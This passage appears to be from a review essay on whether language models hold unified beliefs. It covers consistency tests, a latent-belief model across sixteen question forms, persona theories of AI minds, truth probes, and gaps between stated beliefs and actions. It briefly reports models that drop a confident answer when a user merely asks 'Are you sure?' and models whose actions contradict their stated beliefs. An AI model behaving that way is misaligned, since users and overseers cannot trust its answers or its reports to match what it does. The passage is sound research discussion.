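A set of false statements can be consistent. A system that rejected every statement in BeliefBank's test would break none of the rules, since "if X is a dog, X has a tail" applies only to things the system accepts as dogs. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction, so that having a tail counts in favour of being a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. But these weaker rules can together overturn a correct answer. Macaw said that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice.

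Repeated tests can also miss a stable error. Wu and colleagues found questions, including a cluster in high-school statistics, that models usually got wrong but answered the same way when neutral sentences were added. They call these questions "biased" and suggest that such questions trigger misconceptions shared across models. The office assistant would behave this way if its index and notes were both copied from an old directory. It would answer "Leeds" by every route, so its contradiction rate would be zero.

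Hofweber and colleagues explain the difference in terms of rational requirements. Under a norm of coherence, contradictory beliefs must change, but the norm may not specify which one should go. Choosing between Leeds and York takes evidence about the firm, such as a telephone call or the date of the letterhead. Checking for consistency is still useful because two incompatible answers can't both be right, so an administrator can use contradictions to find errors.

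### When context should change an answer

A system can correctly give different answers to the same question in different contexts. The right answer to "Where is the head office?" depends on which firm and year the user means, and on anything the user has asked the assistant to suppose. A tester has to remove such cases before counting contradictions, or state the firm, the year and any supposition in each question.

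Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret when the assistant has received new evidence. When it changes its answer to "York" after reading the letterhead, it may be revising sensibly. But the correction doesn't last beyond the conversation or get recorded in the ticket, which counts against unified belief.

*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) tests whether models revise their conclusions when a conversation retracts earlier information or adds something new. If an administrator explains that the York letterhead was a printer's error, a model that keeps answering "York" is stable without good reason.

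A user may disagree without giving any evidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* argues that how readily a model should then give way depends on the task and on what users want, but that on average it should not give way more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. An assistant that gave up its confident answer of York after "Are you sure?" but defended a guess about the firm's car park would fail this test, however firm or deferential its designers meant it to be.

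A fair test includes some contexts that should change the answer and some that should not. An assistant that answered "Leeds" to everything would pass every test that added neutral sentences, and would fail only when given a dated notice that the firm had moved.

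## Whether one degree of belief explains many answers

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60 percent probability, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third, so the two answers seem to conflict. But the conflict may arise because people and models are inexact when they turn beliefs into numbers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by asking how well a single degree of belief about a case predicts a model's answers to many kinds of question about it.

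### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case pairs a description with an unknown yes-or-no fact. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's details from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, the model reads what one player can see, and the unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model reads about a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the first of two conditions produces the higher average result.

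The model answered sixteen separate prompts about every case.

| Form of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is the disease, from 0 to 1? |
| Choice among five ratings or ranges | 2 | From "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Decision with no stated stakes | 1 | Screen this patient or not? |
| Decision with a probability threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
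| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs of error | 4 | Missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one |

The examples in the last three rows are equivalent. Someone who only wants the best average result should answer "yes" in each when the probability is above 20 percent.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. The stated probability varies around it:

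stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution has an average of z, and a larger φ keeps the statements closer to it. For a yes-or-no decision j, the equation is

logit Pr(aⱼ = yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z makes "yes" more likely. The threshold is the z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. βⱼ determines how sharply the decisions change around this threshold. The five-way choices follow a similar equation with several thresholds. In these equations, the sixteen answers are independent once z is fixed, so any correlation among them must come from z.

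Suppose two language models both have a threshold of 0.2 for screening. The first has a β of 3 and recommends screening 83 percent of the time when z is 0.3 and 8 percent when z is 0.1. The second has a β of 0.5 and recommends it 57 and 40 percent of the time. Both recommend screening more often when z is higher, but an observer who knew the second model's z could predict its decisions only a little better than by guessing.

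The researchers estimated the equations from training cases, separately for each language model and domain. Because z cannot be observed, they inferred it for each new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They predicted the thirteen decisions from the three answers about probability, then did the reverse.

### Strong and weak models

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate in domains and forms of question that the researchers had left out when estimating the equations. The numerical probability alone gave over 90 percent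 of the predictive performance of all the answers combined.

The thresholds help explain cases like the declined bet. GPT-5.6 Terra is the strongest model whose thresholds the paper plots, and its thresholds came closest to those in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. Their answers still rose with z, so such a model may have one degree of belief that it converts into decisions differently for bets.

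Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which left predictions almost unchanged in all 27 combinations of model and domain. If a model used one estimate of a patient's risk for bets and another for screening, and the two varied separately from patient to patient, a second number should have improved the predictions. The result therefore favours a single row in the access table for all sixteen forms of question.

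It doesn't rule out every kind of fragmentation. α and β would absorb a constant difference between bets and other decisions, and two estimates that nearly always agreed would look like one. Each test set contained only about 100 cases, so the tests could also have missed a small improvement. Having one number per case also doesn't establish that beliefs about different cases fit together. In a game with two werewolves still alive, the probabilities that a villager gives to the other players should add up to 2, and the method doesn't check whether they do.

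The hidden number z might also be something simpler than a belief. If a model rated older patients as more likely to be ill and also recommended screening them more often, age alone could explain much of the agreement between its answers. Wilder accepts in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The equations partly address this problem by requiring answers to rise with z and by using the stated stakes to predict decisions in new domains. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

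### From forms of question to stores

All sixteen prompts about a patient contain the same profile, and the model processes them with the same weights. The study therefore tests whether beliefs are unified across forms of question, not across stores. The office assistant could do very well on all sixteen forms both with search on and with search off, even if its answers favored York in one condition and Leeds in the other.

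The design could be extended to stores. A tester could take several hundred firms, each with a claim such as "the head office is in York", and ask all sixteen forms of question with only the index available, then with only the notes. Each firm i would have a separate hidden number for each route r:

logit Pr(aᵢⱼᵣ = yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(zᵢᵣ)

αⱼ and βⱼ must be the same for both routes. Otherwise, if answers from the notes were always more doubtful than answers from the index, the equations could explain the difference as a way of speaking, even if it came from a difference in belief.

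The tester would then predict answers given through the notes, once from other answers given through the notes and once from answers given through the index. If one body of information guided both routes, the two predictions should be about equally accurate. Separate stores with matching contents would also pass this test, so the tester should next correct the index for a random half of the firms and check whether the hidden numbers for the notes change for those firms.

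### Branches of one model

Smolin and Wilder have already made a comparison of this kind between different runs of one model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain. The measure of interest is

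ICC = (variance between pieces of reasoning) / (total variance for the case)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) would be 0 if all the variation in stated probability came after the shared reasoning, and 1 if every continuation of the same reasoning text gave the same number and different texts gave different numbers. It was typically around 0.5, so about half the variation came from which reasoning text the run had produced.

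The ICC covers only the variation that remains when the case is fixed, so it doesn't show that half of a belief belongs to the run and half to the weights. In a second experiment, the researchers used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were still much better than guessing, so runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs about a case. Predictions based on the same piece of reasoning were usually better, sometimes by a wide margin. The stated probabilities varied even when the reasoning was the same, perhaps partly because the final prompt asks for more reasoning before the number, which creates further branches.

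### The weights, the instance or the persona

These results bear on what holds a belief when different runs of a model disagree. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates, the simplest of which is the model itself, as defined by its weights. Chalmers and, separately, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reject it because a model behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to describe it. Goldstein and Lederman, who are interpretationists, look for an entity whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. By that standard, the branching experiment supports attributing separate beliefs to separate instances where the reasoning changed the answer a lot, and shared beliefs where it made little difference.

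A conversation thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers favours the thread over the single instance because one conversation can pass between models, such as when software sends easy questions to a standard model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Beckmann and Butlin hold that switching models replaces one mind with another. As a model processes text, it stores internal states that its attention mechanism uses at later tokens. A different model can't use these states and has to compute its own from the transcript.

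In their example, Claude was writing a couplet and was asked to rhyme with "grab it". It had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line. If another model took over after the first words of that line, it would receive those words but not the planned rhyme, and might end with "habit". The new model would still have the office assistant's York letterhead, because that is in the transcript, but it would have information from the first model's weights only if it had learned it too.

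A persona is a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. Researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity, known as persona vectors, that change behaviour across many unrelated tasks. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a network contains many possible lines of inference, some perhaps contradictory, and that the persona determines which are active. If so, a persona is an access condition. Research they cite also suggests that a network's persona can affect what it internally represents as true. Roles that a model merely plays in response to a prompt seem shallower, and leave these representations mostly unchanged.

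Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in a conversation. On the model-persona view, the same mind is present wherever a given model adopts a given persona, so the helpful assistant is one mind across thousands of simultaneous conversations.

The second view implies that this mind can believe both P and not-P if two users tell it incompatible news. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. This reply may preserve a single mind, but it doesn't unify the beliefs. Each conversation uses and revises its news separately, so the two pieces of news are in separate fragments whether or not they belong to one believer.

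One sceptical answer is illusionism about characters, which Keeling and Street (2026) describe and Jonathan Birch defends. Illusionists hold that the character in a conversation is a projection in the user's mind and has no mental states. Birch argues that several models may contribute to one conversation, so no continuous mind corresponds to the character, and that little besides the transcript connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin think the stored internal states connect the steps much more closely.

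They tested this with a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being. Asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then altered its stored states at its own earlier words without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through internal states that a transcript doesn't contain. Smolin and Wilder's branching design could compare personas as well as pieces of reasoning, by setting the persona in the prompt and checking whether answers from one persona predict answers from another.

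### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Behaviour can be predictable without revealing how the network represents a case, so some researchers use probes to look for beliefs in its internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

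A simple probe for truth computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the network's internal activity after reading a sentence, w is a direction the probe has learned, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

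| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about facts the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | Its results are logically consistent and survive rewording | It marks "Paris is not in France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activity works across subjects | A probe for cities also works for plants |
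| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing the representation makes its answers worse |

A probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that it tracks truth, because other properties, such as being easy to confirm online, coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe whose original test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probe had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" may follow nearly the same logical pattern as "this is true".

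Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation to decide what to recommend.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to language models, using probes on the activity passed between layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. This standard matters most for the unity of belief because it concerns how the contents of different beliefs fit together.

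A network can represent truth in a uniform format and still hold fragmented beliefs. It could use the same direction to mark "the head office is in York" as true when the letterhead is in its context and "the head office is in Leeds" as true when the letterhead is absent. A probe that worked perfectly in both conditions would reveal the disagreement but wouldn't reduce it.

### When a probe fails in a new subject

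Suppose a probe trained to separate true from false sentences about cities performs no better than chance on sentences about plants. The network may represent truth differently in the two subjects, it may have learned little about plants, or the probe may never have detected truth, even in the sentences about cities.

A probe can also fail because of its design. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activity while it was still reasoning. Linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance in every layer. Attention probes, which combine information from many tokens, could predict the answer from the later half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1 and the last three quarters in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Anyone who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that the activity didn't contain the answer.

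A researcher can narrow down the explanations by checking that the model answers questions about plants correctly and then training a new probe on plants. If the new probe works and also handles negations, the information was there in another form. As evidence of this, Herrmann and Levinstein mention that the best direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They say a network with such piecemeal methods would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also think uniformity depends partly on what researchers can measure, so better methods may reveal a common pattern where simple probes found several.

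Even if the network uses different directions for facts about cities and plants, it might not revise the two kinds of fact separately, and only an edit could test whether it does.

### Stated beliefs and actions

The standard of use requires that a belief guide what a model does. Pal and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* provides two ways to test whether they match without assuming anything about a model's preferences.

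The first test looks for information that appears in a model's decisions but not in its stated beliefs. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 percent probability of having a disease. If 40 percent of the patients in this group whom it recommends for testing have the disease, compared with 20 percent of the others, its decisions contain information missing from the stated probability. The second test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. An agent that stated probabilities and made decisions at random could pass the first test but not the second.

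In simplified medical tasks, all the models' stated beliefs fell short of what their decisions revealed, but only slightly for the strongest models. The office assistant might do worse on the second test. If documents raised its stated probability of York while an old note kept it booking tickets to Leeds, its bookings would not follow its stated belief.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports a weaker match between models' stated beliefs and their actions in games where players lack some of the information. On a scale where 0 percent is chance agreement and 100 percent is full consistency, the match was only 5 to 24 percent. Where the action varied with the state of the game, a Qwen model and a Mistral model did somewhat better than chance, while an OLMo model did not. The researchers asked for the belief and the action in separate calls, and the change in wording may explain part of the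 mismatch. Their standard was also stricter than Smolin and Wilder's, because an action had to be the best response to the stated belief, whereas Smolin and Wilder let each form of question have its own threshold.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared actions with beliefs that they read from internal activity. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move around a grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. The researchers also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The gap for an action a is

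R = max over a′ of E[value of a′] − E[value of a]

where each average E weighs the possible states by the probabilities from the probes. R is 0 if the model takes the action that its own estimated beliefs and values favour.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after written reasoning. The probes' estimates became less certain after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a more precise representation of the grid. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the inferred values predicted new actions only 29 percent of the time before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. In three of the failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its way.

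Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the model's next action. When they gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from another decision, it usually chose the action that matched that reasoning. Editing its internal activity had much less effect, even where probes could read that activity well. Information can therefore be easy to read from a network without determining its behaviour, so the probe's accuracy and the network's use of the information need separate tests.

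The office assistant's statements and actions could also differ because the booking step never received the York letterhead. But if the assistant said that the head office was in York and still booked Leeds with the letterhead in the booking prompt, connecting the stores would not be enough to correct its bookings.
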